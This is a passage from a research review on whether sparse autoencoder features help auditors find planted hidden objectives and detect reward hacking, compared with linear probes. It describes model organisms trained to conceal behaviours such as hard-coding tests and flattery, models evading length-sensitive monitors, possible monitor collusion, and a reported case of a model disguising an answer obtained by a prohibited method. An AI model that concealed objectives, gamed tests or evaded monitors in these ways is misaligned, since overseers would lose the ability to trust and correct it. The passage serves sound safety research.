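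A more practical problem for an auditor is labelling the feature. Someone who looked up the texts that activate it most in ordinary conversations would probably call it "chemistry and technical writing" and move on. Its other role is visible only in transcripts from the trained model, and mainly to a reader who recognises an encouragement to vote as an error from the list, which Sheshadri and colleagues had. They did not run an auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective. They also give examples of the feature firing but no hit rate or false-alarm rate, so it's hard to say how often it would mislead an auditor who relied on it.

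Later work on the same model has the same limitation. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* began with responses already sorted into concealing and confessing, which an auditor would not have.

### A test without the planted documents

The closest thing to a blind test of a ready-made SAE comes from Anthropic's 2026 work on natural language autoencoders (NLAs). An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under investigation. One describes an activation briefly in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate rebuilding. Unlike an SAE feature, the output needs no separate label.

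Anthropic tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on the Haiku model organism. Auditors without access to the training data that had planted the hidden motivation found it 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. Both the NLAs and the SAEs had been trained only on generic data. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, also say that auditors with earlier tools such as SAEs had not identified the cause without access to the training data.

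This result gives little support for using generic SAEs to find a hidden objective, but the comparison with NLAs isn't entirely fair. The part of an NLA that writes descriptions starts as a copy of the audited model, which was trained on the planted documents, so it may already be able to recognise a reference to the Oxford study. An SAE learns its dictionary from scratch, without that knowledge. The 3% figure is also hard to compare with the three wins in 2025, because the auditors this time were AI agents instead of teams of people.

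The result is also consistent with feature 30277 responding to the exploitation of reward-model errors, since a feature can do so without any auditor realising it. Finding out whether this happens often would require a repeatable experiment with more than one planted objective.

### AuditBench

A human auditing game is hard to repeat because participants can't play again once they know the answer. *AuditBench* replaces the human participants with an AI agent and uses 56 models instead of one. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering the user, becoming increasingly cheerful, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations and hard-coding test cases.

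The researchers made four models for each behaviour, one for each combination of two ways to plant it and two ways to train against confessing it. They planted the behaviour with either 3,000 example conversations showing it, mixed with as many ordinary ones, or 40,000 documents describing it. To make the models conceal it, they used either supervised fine-tuning on answers with the confessions removed, or Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to do. The models trained with KTO confessed less.

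The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made 10 guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

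With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Many of these successes involved behaviours that show up in ordinary answers, such as flattery, which the agent could detect without a confession. The most successful tool was scaffolded text completion, at 58.0%. In text completion, the target continues raw text outside any chat format. The scaffolded version has another model write up to 100 varied openings, runs the target on all of them and returns the results. Scaffolded prefilling reached 51.6%, and a scaffolded tool that has the target write the user's messages reached 53.2%.

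SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target. White-box tools as a group did better than chat alone only on some models. Where the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used supervised fine-tuning to train the model not to confess it, the five white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained with KTO, white-box tools did on average 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone.

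Text completion reached 86.6% or 82.6% on models trained on documents, depending on how they were trained against confessing. Those models had learned to continue text about PRISM-4's behaviour, so raw text is a natural way to elicit that material. This success doesn't mean that black-box tools solve the problem. On models that had learned from example conversations and then gone through KTO, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. The 2025 SAE also benefited from planted documents, so its result and the text-completion result may be less informative about models that picked up a behaviour without reading a description of it.

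### The case where an SAE helped

The SAE tool clearly helped on only one model, which expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAE features. The features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and they led the agent to ask about AI policy until the selective bias became clear.

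This shows that a feature list can lead an agent to a behaviour it would otherwise miss, but it is weaker evidence that SAEs help in general. If the tool made no difference, a gap at least this large between two sets of 16 runs would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time (Fisher's exact test), and the benchmark has 56 models in which such a gap could appear. *AuditBench* also presents this as a case where a tool made the difference, so it isn't a random example.

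The model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, including to choose a filtering threshold for the SAE, so the SAE should do somewhat better on it than on a new model. Even here, scaffolded text completion and scaffolded prefilling did better than the SAE, each finding the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, found it in 14.

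A feature labelled "AI regulation" gives the auditor a topic to ask about, and a few questions on that topic bring out the bias. A label is less likely to suggest the right test for reward hacking. An auditor who finds a feature for programming can check the model's code, but the label doesn't show which of many possible faults to look for.

### When relevant evidence does not help

One model was trained to hard-code test cases in impossible problems and present the result as a complete solution. The SAE tool surfaced a feature directly related to this hidden behaviour, labelled as specifications for the input and output format of competitive programming problems. The agent still generally failed to find the behaviour. It asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and did not test whether the model hard-coded answers.

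A tool can provide relevant evidence without making the agent more successful. *AuditBench* calls this the tool-to-agent gap and finds three reasons for it.

One problem is that agents use tools too little or use them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered ordinary text completion, the agent never used it. The scaffolded version reliably exposed the behaviour of some document-trained models, but agents with the ordinary version succeeded on those models only about 15% of the time. Agents with prefilling often started the target's response with words it would probably have written anyway, which reveals very little.

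Tools can also distract an agent from questions that would have worked. One configuration gave agents summaries of conversations produced by Petri, an automated auditing system. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from Petri. Another tool steered the model towards honesty, but the steered model often admitted to faults it didn't have, and agents spent their effort on the false confessions. That tool reduced the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

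The remaining reason is that checking a hypothesis against evidence is easier than thinking of the right one. The programming feature is an example, but the difficulty isn't specific to features. For the model that becomes more cheerful as a conversation continues, the Petri summaries described its growing enthusiasm directly, but the agents took it for sycophancy and missed the behaviour.

Only this last reason clearly concerns SAE features. The other two may also apply to them, but the examples come from other tools. The distinction matters for improving SAE audits because using the tool more often would not have helped an agent that already had the relevant label but could not tell what it meant.

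### Recognising a feature and choosing one

*AuditBench* and the replication measured different things, so the finding in *AuditBench* that features barely help is compatible with the replication's discovery of a promising feature. In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they had planted and checked whether any prominent feature matched it. The agent in *AuditBench* had to use features to identify a behaviour it didn't already know.

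*AuditBench* makes the same distinction. Before running a full investigation, it used a language model that had been told the hidden behaviour to judge whether tool outputs revealed that behaviour or pointed to the right area. It did this partly to separate the quality of the evidence from the difficulty of generating a hypothesis. A tool can therefore score well in this evaluation without helping an agent work out what to look for.

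Auditing with features is harder when the auditor doesn't know what behavior to look for, partly because there are more labels to consider. The SAE tool takes the top 50 features at every token of 50 prompts. If each prompt is 30 tokens long, that makes 75,000 readings before filtering, though many features will recur. Someone who knows that the model hard-codes tests can search the labels for anything about programming, but someone who doesn't must also consider the labels about law, emotions and geography, most of which will reflect only the prompt.

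Even an auditor who notices the right feature can't conclude much from it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a behaviour $B$ after seeing a feature $F$:

$$P(B \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid B)\,P(B)}{P(F \mid B)\,P(B) + P(F \mid \text{not } B)\,P(\text{not } B)} .$$

As an invented example, suppose that a programming feature is prominent in 90% of models that hard-code tests and in 5% of other models, and that an auditor initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a model hard-codes tests. Seeing the feature raises this to about 15%. A feature can therefore be closely related to a behaviour even if most models with the feature don't have the behaviour. A 15% chance would justify testing the model on impossible coding problems, which could show whether it hard-codes tests, but this only helps an auditor who has already thought of hard-coding.

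Feature 30277 would be even harder to use in this way because its label, "chemistry terms", would mislead an auditor about where to look, while the programming label at least named the right area.

### Limits of the test

*AuditBench* tested SAEs too narrowly to judge them in general. Its SAE tool returned features from a single layer on 50 fixed prompts, which were general questions for investigating a model, such as asking about its goals. A feature active only during cheating would probably never appear in the tool's output. The agent could not supply its own prompts, so if it suspected hard-coded tests, it could not give the model a task with contradictory tests and look at the features active while the model wrote the special case. Sheshadri and colleagues, by contrast, looked at feature 30277 on transcripts where the model was exploiting errors.

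The filtering may also have removed useful features. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded features that seemed low-level or syntactic, then token positions where the remaining features had no common theme. The researchers found that weaker filtering let in too much noise. But if a cheating feature appeared among unrelated ones, the filter might have discarded the whole position as incoherent.

A stronger investigator might also make better use of the same list. The researchers expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents become more capable. But a stronger agent would probably also do better with chat alone, so the SAE's relative contribution might not grow.

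Most of the 14 behaviours are not reward hacking. Hard-coding test cases is the clearest match. Another behaviour, writing reward functions with exploitable flaws, is related, but those rewards are for some other system. Even the model that hard-codes test cases learned to do so from demonstrations or documents, not from being rewarded for passing tests. The researchers note that such narrow training may change a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representations, which could make these models easier to audit than models whose faults arose more diffusely. If so, SAEs performed poorly even on relatively easy targets.

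*How to train your model organism* (2026) examines how far such results depend on the planted model. Its agent had 15 turns to find a bias planted in models for clinical use. One of the agent's tools ranked SAE features by activation and relabelled them using texts from MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. Relabelling addresses part of the problem with feature 30277, because labels drawn from ordinary conversations can miss what a feature represents in specialised text. It does not help when training gives a feature a new role, unless someone also examines the feature on the trained model's own answers.

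To study the tool-to-agent gap, *How to train your model organism* scored the relevant information in each tool's output separately from the agent's success. It also found that black-box auditing success correlated strongly with how often a model stated its bias ($\rho = 0.79$). An audit's success rate therefore partly reflects how readily the model states its planted bias, and a comparison between SAEs and prompting could come out differently on models that rarely do so.

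### Developers' own audits

Developers have started to use features on models without a planted fault. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on monitoring internal activations across reinforcement-learning transcripts. An outside summary, *Section 4b*, says an automated pipeline monitored post-training samples using SAE features for reward hacking, deception and other concepts. The card also discusses cases where the model covered up wrongdoing. In one, it had obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method and tried to disguise how accurate its answer was. In the newsletter *Agentic AI*, kenhuangus reports that features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the relevant reasoning, and says they confirmed what the behaviour already implied. The features were therefore useful supporting evidence, but they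 did not reveal an objective that nobody suspected. Such a discovery would also be harder to verify than one in an auditing game, because a production model comes with no answer to check against. As Šekrst and Geld point out in their criticism of NLAs, the only known hidden objectives are the ones researchers have planted.

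## Do features detect reward hacking better than a simple linear probe?

Detecting a known fault is easier than auditing for an unknown one because a developer can train a classifier on labelled examples of the known fault. The classifier can take either SAE features or raw activations as input. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so its features are only worth using for this if they make the classifier more accurate or easier to check.

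### A monitor built on SAE features

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor of this kind in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They trained two adapters for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B). Adapters are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without altering the original weights. They trained the hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a 2025 dataset of harmless tasks with answers that exploit the scoring method, for example by stuffing in keywords. They trained the control adapter on Stanford Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers.

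The monitor reads the last four layers. Each layer has its own SAE with 8,000 features, trained on activations from both adapters. The monitor standardises each feature (subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation), then compresses the features with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces them with a smaller number of weighted combinations that keep as much of the variation as possible. A logistic regression turns the result into a probability for token $t$ at layer $\ell$:

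$$p_{t,\ell} = \sigma\big(w_\ell \cdot \mathrm{PCA}_\ell(\mathrm{Std}_\ell(f_{t,\ell})) + b_\ell\big) .$$

The score for a whole response is the average over its tokens $\mathcal{T}$ and the monitored layers $\mathcal{L}$:

$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|} \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} p_{t,\ell} .$$

The monitor flags the response if this reaches 0.5. When the model reasons before answering, $\mathcal{T}$ covers only the reasoning.

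Wilhelm and colleagues then tested the monitor on held-out adapters, whose training data was 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples, with the rest from Alpaca. GPT-4o judged whether each answer exploited the scoring method. The table gives the monitor's F1 score against those judgments when the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

| Hacking data in training | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
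|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The monitor's average probability also rose with the share of hacking data, though less regularly for Qwen.

### What the monitor learned to recognise

The classifier's training labels identify which adapter produced each activation, so if the hack adapter answered honestly, every token of that answer still counted as hacking. The two adapters learned from different datasets, so their answers probably also differ in tone, length and phrasing. Giving both the same prompts controls for the questions but not for the style of the answers. The monitor may therefore detect that an adapter was trained on School of Reward Hacks, which could help someone vet an adapter from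 an unknown source but not decide which answers to distrust. *hacktrace* (2026), a detector for reward hacking in generated code, instead takes its labels from GPT-5.4's judgments of what the model did, with a human audit of the labels.

The F1 scores against GPT-4o's judgments partly address this problem, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how often each adapter cheated. A monitor that flags every answer catches every hack, and its precision equals $p$, the share of answers that are hacks. Its score is

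$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p} .$$

Wilhelm and colleagues do not report what share of each adapter's answers were hacks, which makes the monitor's scores hard to interpret. If 82% of the Falcon hack adapter's answers were hacks, flagging every answer would score 0.90, the same as the monitor. If only 25% of the 5% adapter's answers were hacks, flagging every answer would score 0.40, and the monitor's 0.907 would be impressive. Some scores in the table also repeat exactly, such as Falcon's 0.868 at both 10% and 90%. If the test set is small, these repeats could be a coincidence, and small differences between scores would mean little.

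Wilhelm and colleagues argue that the monitor can detect hacking even when the output looks harmless. The F1 scores can't support this, because GPT-4o judged only the output. If the monitor correctly flagged a hack that GPT-4o missed, the flag would count as a false alarm.

The monitor also gives up much of the readability that might justify using an SAE. Each PCA component combines many features, so a large weight on a component doesn't identify a feature that someone could look up. It is possible to undo this, since every step after the SAE is linear until the final $\sigma$. If component $k$ gives feature $i$ a weight of $P_{ki}$, and the feature's standard deviation is $s_i$, then its overall weight in the classifier is

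$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{s_i} \sum_k P_{ki}\, w_k .$$

The paper does not report these weights. PCA may also discard the most useful features. After standardisation every feature has the same variance, so the leading components capture groups of features that vary together. A rare feature that fires only on a particular cheat would not belong to a large group, and PCA could discard most of its variation.

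Averaging a monitor's scores over tokens can also hide a short cheat. If a model writes 100 tokens and the monitor gives 0.95 to the five that contain the cheat and 0.1 to the rest, the average is only about 0.14. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found a related weakness in probes that watched for reward hacking during training without an SAE. Logistic regressions on averaged activations, or on the last token alone, were very sensitive to response length, and the model easily evaded them as its responses grew longer. The study replaced them with a small network that scores each token and learns which tokens to attend to.

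Most importantly for the comparison with probes, Wilhelm and colleagues did not train a classifier on the raw activations. They argue that raw activations are hard to interpret and to transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model, but they don't test this. Training one would have taken little extra work, since they had already recorded the activations to feed into the SAE. Their results show that a classifier can separate the adapters using SAE features, but not that SAE features work better than raw activations.

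### Why a raw probe should be hard to beat

A linear probe can read any direction $u$ in the activation. Since an activation is the SAE's reconstruction plus its error, the probe's reading has two parts:

$$u \cdot h = u \cdot \hat h + u \cdot \varepsilon .$$

A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations doesn't have access to the reconstruction error. If that error differs between cheating and honest examples, only a probe on the raw activations can use the difference.

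A probe on the features themselves faces a similar limit. Without the ReLU, a weighted sum of features would be

$$\sum_i \beta_i (w_i \cdot h + b_i) = \Big(\sum_i \beta_i w_i\Big) \cdot h + \text{constant} ,$$

which is just a raw probe along one particular direction. A raw probe could learn the same direction, or a better one. The sparsity step then discards information. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a TopK SAE with $k = 64$ describes each token by at most 64 non-zero numbers. A small change in the activation that alters none of those numbers, and doesn't change which features are active, is invisible to the feature probe.

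An SAE can discard more information than its overall reconstruction score suggests. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B. The SAEs reproduced 99.96% of the variance in the layer's activations, but nearly all of this variance lay along a single direction, which carried a few extremely large values. Outside that direction, the SAEs missed 33% of the variance. The missing variance doesn't necessarily matter for predicting a given label. A modified SAE cut this error by about a third, but the average accuracy of probes on 20 of its features changed by less than one percentage point across four text-classification tasks.

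The ReLU can also give feature probes an advantage. Suppose honest answers have a value of 0 along some direction, while one kind of cheat has a value of 2 and another has −2. No single threshold on that direction separates cheating from honesty, but a classifier that adds two features, one active above 1 and the other below −1, would catch both cheats. An SAE might also help when labels are scarce or unreliable. A raw probe has thousands of weights and can fit chance patterns in its training examples, whereas a classifier limited to a few meaningful features is less able to do this. The controlled comparisons were mostly designed to test this idea.

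### 113 datasets and four difficult conditions

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets of texts with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a tweet expresses happiness. They worked mainly with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. For the SAE probe, they encoded the activation at the last token, kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. For the baselines, they applied logistic regression, regression after PCA, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network to the raw activations.

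If a researcher tries many SAEs and reports whichever does best on the test set, an SAE will sometimes win by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by picking the method with the best validation score on each dataset, then recording its test AUC. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

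They then made the task harder in three ways that should favour the SAE. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any of these settings. They also flipped up to half of the training labels. Corrupted labels make validation scores unreliable, so for this test they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better.

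In the last condition, the test texts for eight tasks differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language or containing altered names. Logistic regression generally performed better than the SAE probe on these tasks. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. A feature that detects special-casing a test in Python might fail in the same way on another programming language.

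Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, they describe the results as substantially more negative than those they posted a few months earlier.

Most of these tasks involve classifying what a text says or where it came from, whereas a reward-hacking monitor has to identify what a model is doing as it writes. Features could still have an advantage on some particular property despite the negative average, but that average makes it risky to assume so without testing a raw probe.

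### Reading more than one token

All these probes use activations from only the last token, which would be a poor choice for detecting hard-coded answers because the special case may come halfway through a program. One remedy is max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. Ma and colleagues used it to search for reasoning features.

Max-pooling suits features better than raw activations. Suppose two tokens have raw activations $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$. Taking the maximum of each coordinate gives $(3, 3)$, which points in a direction that neither token had. Each feature has its own meaning, so its highest value is still useful to the classifier even if other features peaked on other tokens.

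When Kantamneni and colleagues max-pooled the features, SAE probes beat the last-token baseline 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% without pooling. But this compares a method that sees the whole text with one that sees a single token. They therefore gave the raw activations their own form of pooling:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot h_s}} .$$

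The attention-pooled probe learns both $v$, which detects the property, and $q$, which sets the weight of each token. When this probe was added to the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), a study from OpenAI, is more favourable to SAEs. It used an SAE with about half a million features, trained on 136 billion tokens of activations from the GPT-4o base model and then adapted to chat. The study tested detectors for harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and positive or negative film reviews. On the first three tasks, a probe on max-pooled SAE features did better than a probe on the last token's raw activations. On film reviews, the SAE probe did worse when training data was limited, probably because the last token already held most of the relevant information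 and the other tokens added noise.

Tillman and Mossing also tried max-pooling the raw activations and averaging normalised activations over all tokens, but both made the raw probe worse. They did not try an attention-pooled probe, the baseline that removed more than half of the SAE's wins in the other study. Their results are good evidence that max-pooled features beat a last-token probe on some tasks, but part of the advantage may come from using the whole text. The classifier worked just as well when they pooled the features' values before the activation function had set most of them to zero. On these tasks, the SAE seems to have been useful as a large collection of directions to pool, with sparsity at each token mattering little.

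The advantage was less reliable on unfamiliar data. Tillman and Mossing trained on English texts and tested on other languages, and trained on one conversation format and tested on another. In two of the four cases, SAE probes generalised worse than raw probes that scored the same on familiar data.

When there is computing power to spare, Tillman and Mossing recommend a method that uses no SAE. It appends a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and trains a probe on the model's raw activation just before it would answer. This needed the fewest labelled examples and generalised well. However, they warn that the question might prompt a model to collude with the one it is monitoring, particularly if the two share weights, which is a weakness when monitoring for reward hacking. A probe that uses only activations from the original conversation does not give the model that cue.

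### Harmful requests and a near-perfect probe

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar comparison in 2025 to decide how much more work to put into SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to recognise requests with harmful intent. To make the task difficult, they added jailbreaks (instructions designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request) to some of the harmful prompts. They also put harmful wording in innocent tasks, such as counting the words in a text. The final test used different source datasets, jailbreaks and innocent tasks from the training set.

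A linear probe on the raw activations reached an AUC of about 0.999 on this shifted test. A single SAE feature could not fit the training examples well. A probe using around 20 features fitted them and did well on similar data, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the shifted test. Smith and colleagues had expected the feature probe to do better there, because they thought a handful of meaningful features would pick up fewer accidental patterns. Further training the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap between the two probes.

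To test whether the SAE was discarding useful information, they also trained a linear probe on its reconstruction $\hat h$. With the original SAE, this probe's AUC was only 0.002 below the raw probe's on familiar test data, but 0.048 below on the shifted test. There, the raw probe ranked a harmless request above a harmful one in about one pair in a thousand, compared with about one in twenty for the reconstruction probe. The information in the SAE's error term therefore mattered mainly for generalising to the shifted data.

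The gap has several possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a single concept inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no feature for it. Or the model may represent it clearly, but the SAE fails to learn it. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes but say it is hard to draw a clear conclusion. This experiment and other negative results led the team to give SAE research a lower priority, although they still consider SAEs useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

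### Properties closer to cheating

Deception and sycophancy are closer to reward hacking than harmful requests are, because the label describes the model's behaviour and not the user's. Smith and colleagues mention work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared probes on SAE features and raw activations in Gemma-2-27B, using the same layer and examples. The SAE features did about as well as raw activations or slightly worse on most datasets, so the SAE mostly preserved the signal but did not make deception easier to detect. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) found that an SAE probe was less accurate than a probe on raw activations at detecting sycophancy in two smaller Gemma models, but the SAE probe relied on a few features with large weights, while the raw probe spread its weight over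 thousands of dimensions.

By contrast, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) found an advantage for SAE features. It studied a deliberately poisoned reward model with 7 billion parameters, whose preferences shifted when someone paraphrased a text, inserted a backdoor trigger or injected an instruction. On activations from layer 12, a detector that used SAE features did far better than a linear probe on the raw activations. Other classifiers on the raw activations, and one that used PCA, also did worse than the SAE detector. The comparison with several baselines makes this stronger evidence that an SAE can sometimes make a fault much easier to detect.

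This result may not carry over to language models that cheat. A planted trigger is a fixed pattern that an SAE could represent with its own feature, but a model can special-case a test in many ways. The poisoned model also scores answers instead of writing them. A language model trained on those scores could learn to exploit their faults, which makes the faults relevant to reward hacking, but detecting an unstable score is a different task from detecting a model that exploits it.

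None of these studies compared SAE features with a linear probe on raw activations for detecting reward hacking. Wilhelm and colleagues used an SAE but no raw probe. The training-time monitors in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* and the difference-in-means monitor that Meek and colleagues built for Qwen3.5-27B used raw activations without an SAE. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) compared its gradient-based method with a linear classifier on raw activations from solutions to maths problems. A fair test would train both kinds of probe on the same labelled hacks, apply both to the whole response, and evaluate them on kinds of hack that were absent from training. The results on other properties suggest that the raw probe would do at least as well.

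### Discovery and detection

Some researchers think these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but argue that they are powerful for discovering unknown ones. They say this distinction separates the negative results on SAEs from the positive ones. A probe needs labels, so it cannot match SAEs at discovering unknown concepts. A later version of the paper lists auditing and safety among the possible uses.

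SAE features led to some discoveries during the comparisons themselves. In the DeepMind study, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. Smith and colleagues corrected this before their main comparison. They point out that this makes the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs, because the raw probe benefited from a dataset that an SAE had helped to clean.

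Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A feature for full stops and other punctuation separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. But they could have found this without an SAE, because the ordinary probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. The SAE's advantage here is mostly convenience, since public databases already describe many of its features. An SAE can also split a classifier into several independent cues, whereas the texts that most activate a probe may show only the strongest one.

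For reward hacking, using SAE features to check what a probe detects could be more valuable than a small gain in accuracy. If a probe meant to detect hard-coded answers actually responded to broken tests, splitting its direction into SAE features could expose the mistake before anyone relied on the probe. The developer could then add honest responses to broken tests to the training data and retrain the probe on raw activations, without using the SAE in the final monitor.

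Marks, who led the 2025 auditing game, disputed Smith and colleagues' interpretation of their results in a discussion of their post, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. The experiments test whether a classifier improves when it depends on only a few concepts, and it might not, however good the SAE is. One of the researchers behind the post replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggests the SAE hadn't found the right concepts. Both points seem reasonable. The results are a good reason to prefer raw probes for detection, but they are weaker evidence about whether SAE features describe the model accurately.

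Marks thinks a fairer test would have a person read the features and exclude the irrelevant ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a version of this using a language model instead of a person. On two of three tasks, removing features that seemed irrelevant raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, because a feature can have a relevant description and still fail on shifted data, as the "living room" feature did in French.

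Audits also support the discovery argument less than datasets do. The generic SAE in *AuditBench* rarely helped an agent find a planted behaviour. Marks himself notes that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline in the auditing game, which makes the SAE's success there less impressive.

Marks sees most of the potential value in a different problem, where people know what they are worried about but can't collect examples that isolate it. In earlier work, he and others took a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies, relying partly on gender, and removed the features related to gender without labelled data that separated gender from profession. He concedes that deleting gendered words later proved effective too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Another commenter doubted that developers would face this problem often if they put as much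 effort into creating data as into interpretability.

Examples of hard-coded answers are easy to make, which supports the commenter's view. Examples of reward-model sycophancy are harder to label. A model might give an answer because it believes the answer is correct or because it expects a reward model to like it, and in most training examples both motives lead to the same answer. Labels based on the answer therefore can't train a probe to distinguish the motives. An SAE might have separate features for the two, though only an intervention could confirm this.

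## Are the features that predict cheating the ones that cause it?

A feature can predict cheating perfectly and have no effect on it. Suppose a model has just written the line that returns "false" for 7, and a feature for special cases in code becomes active on the next token. A monitor could use that feature to detect the cheat, but deleting the feature would not prevent the cheat, because the model has already written the line.

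A feature can predict cheating without causing it even if it activates at the right time. Guo and colleagues give a minimal example in which two coordinates of an activation always have the same value, $h = (x, x)$, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output exactly, but changing that coordinate doesn't affect the output. More data of the same kind would not reveal this, because the two coordinates differ only when someone edits one of them. Similarly, a feature for broken tests could predict hard-coding well, but deleting it might only make the model worse at spotting broken tests.

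### Ranking features by the probe and by the model

*Decodability is Not Causality* compares the features that matter to a probe with the features that matter to the model's answer. Its probe has weights $w$ and detects whether a statement is true. On the SAE's reconstruction, the probe's score is the sum of $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$ over all features, plus a constant, so raising $f_i$ by one changes the score by

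$$c_i = w \cdot d_i .$$

The probe ranking sorts features by $|c_i|$, which measures how closely each feature's direction aligns with the probe.

The gradient ranking measures how sensitive the model's answer is to each feature. The model answers "True" or "False", and its preference between them is the margin

$$M(x) = \text{logit}(\text{True}) - \text{logit}(\text{False}) ,$$

where a logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token. The ranking averages the size of the gradient over all statements $x$:

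$$A_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\left|\frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial f_i}\right|\,\right] .$$

Neither formula includes the feature's activation $f_i$, but the effect of ablation depends on it. To a first approximation, ablating feature $i$ changes the margin by $-f_i\,\partial M/\partial f_i$. Ablating a feature with a gradient of 2 therefore has no effect if the feature is never active, whereas ablating one with a gradient of 0.5 and an activation of 4 lowers the margin by about 2.

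### The True/False experiment

The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, and told it to answer incorrectly. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. They took activations from layer 20 at the last token of the prompt and used an SAE with 16,384 features.

The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, and the overlap was 11–14% for lists of 16 to 200 features. Chance would produce less than one match in the top 100, so the rankings are related. Still, most of the features that aligned best with the probe were not the ones the answer was most sensitive to.

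The researchers then ablated groups of features of equal size. Ablating 16 features that ranked highly on both lists (shared features) flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 flipped it on 27%. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6% of answers, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe, shifting its score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. The model still always answered "True" or "False".

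The difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller on new data. When the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

They also compared several ways to choose 16 features, averaging the results over five runs:

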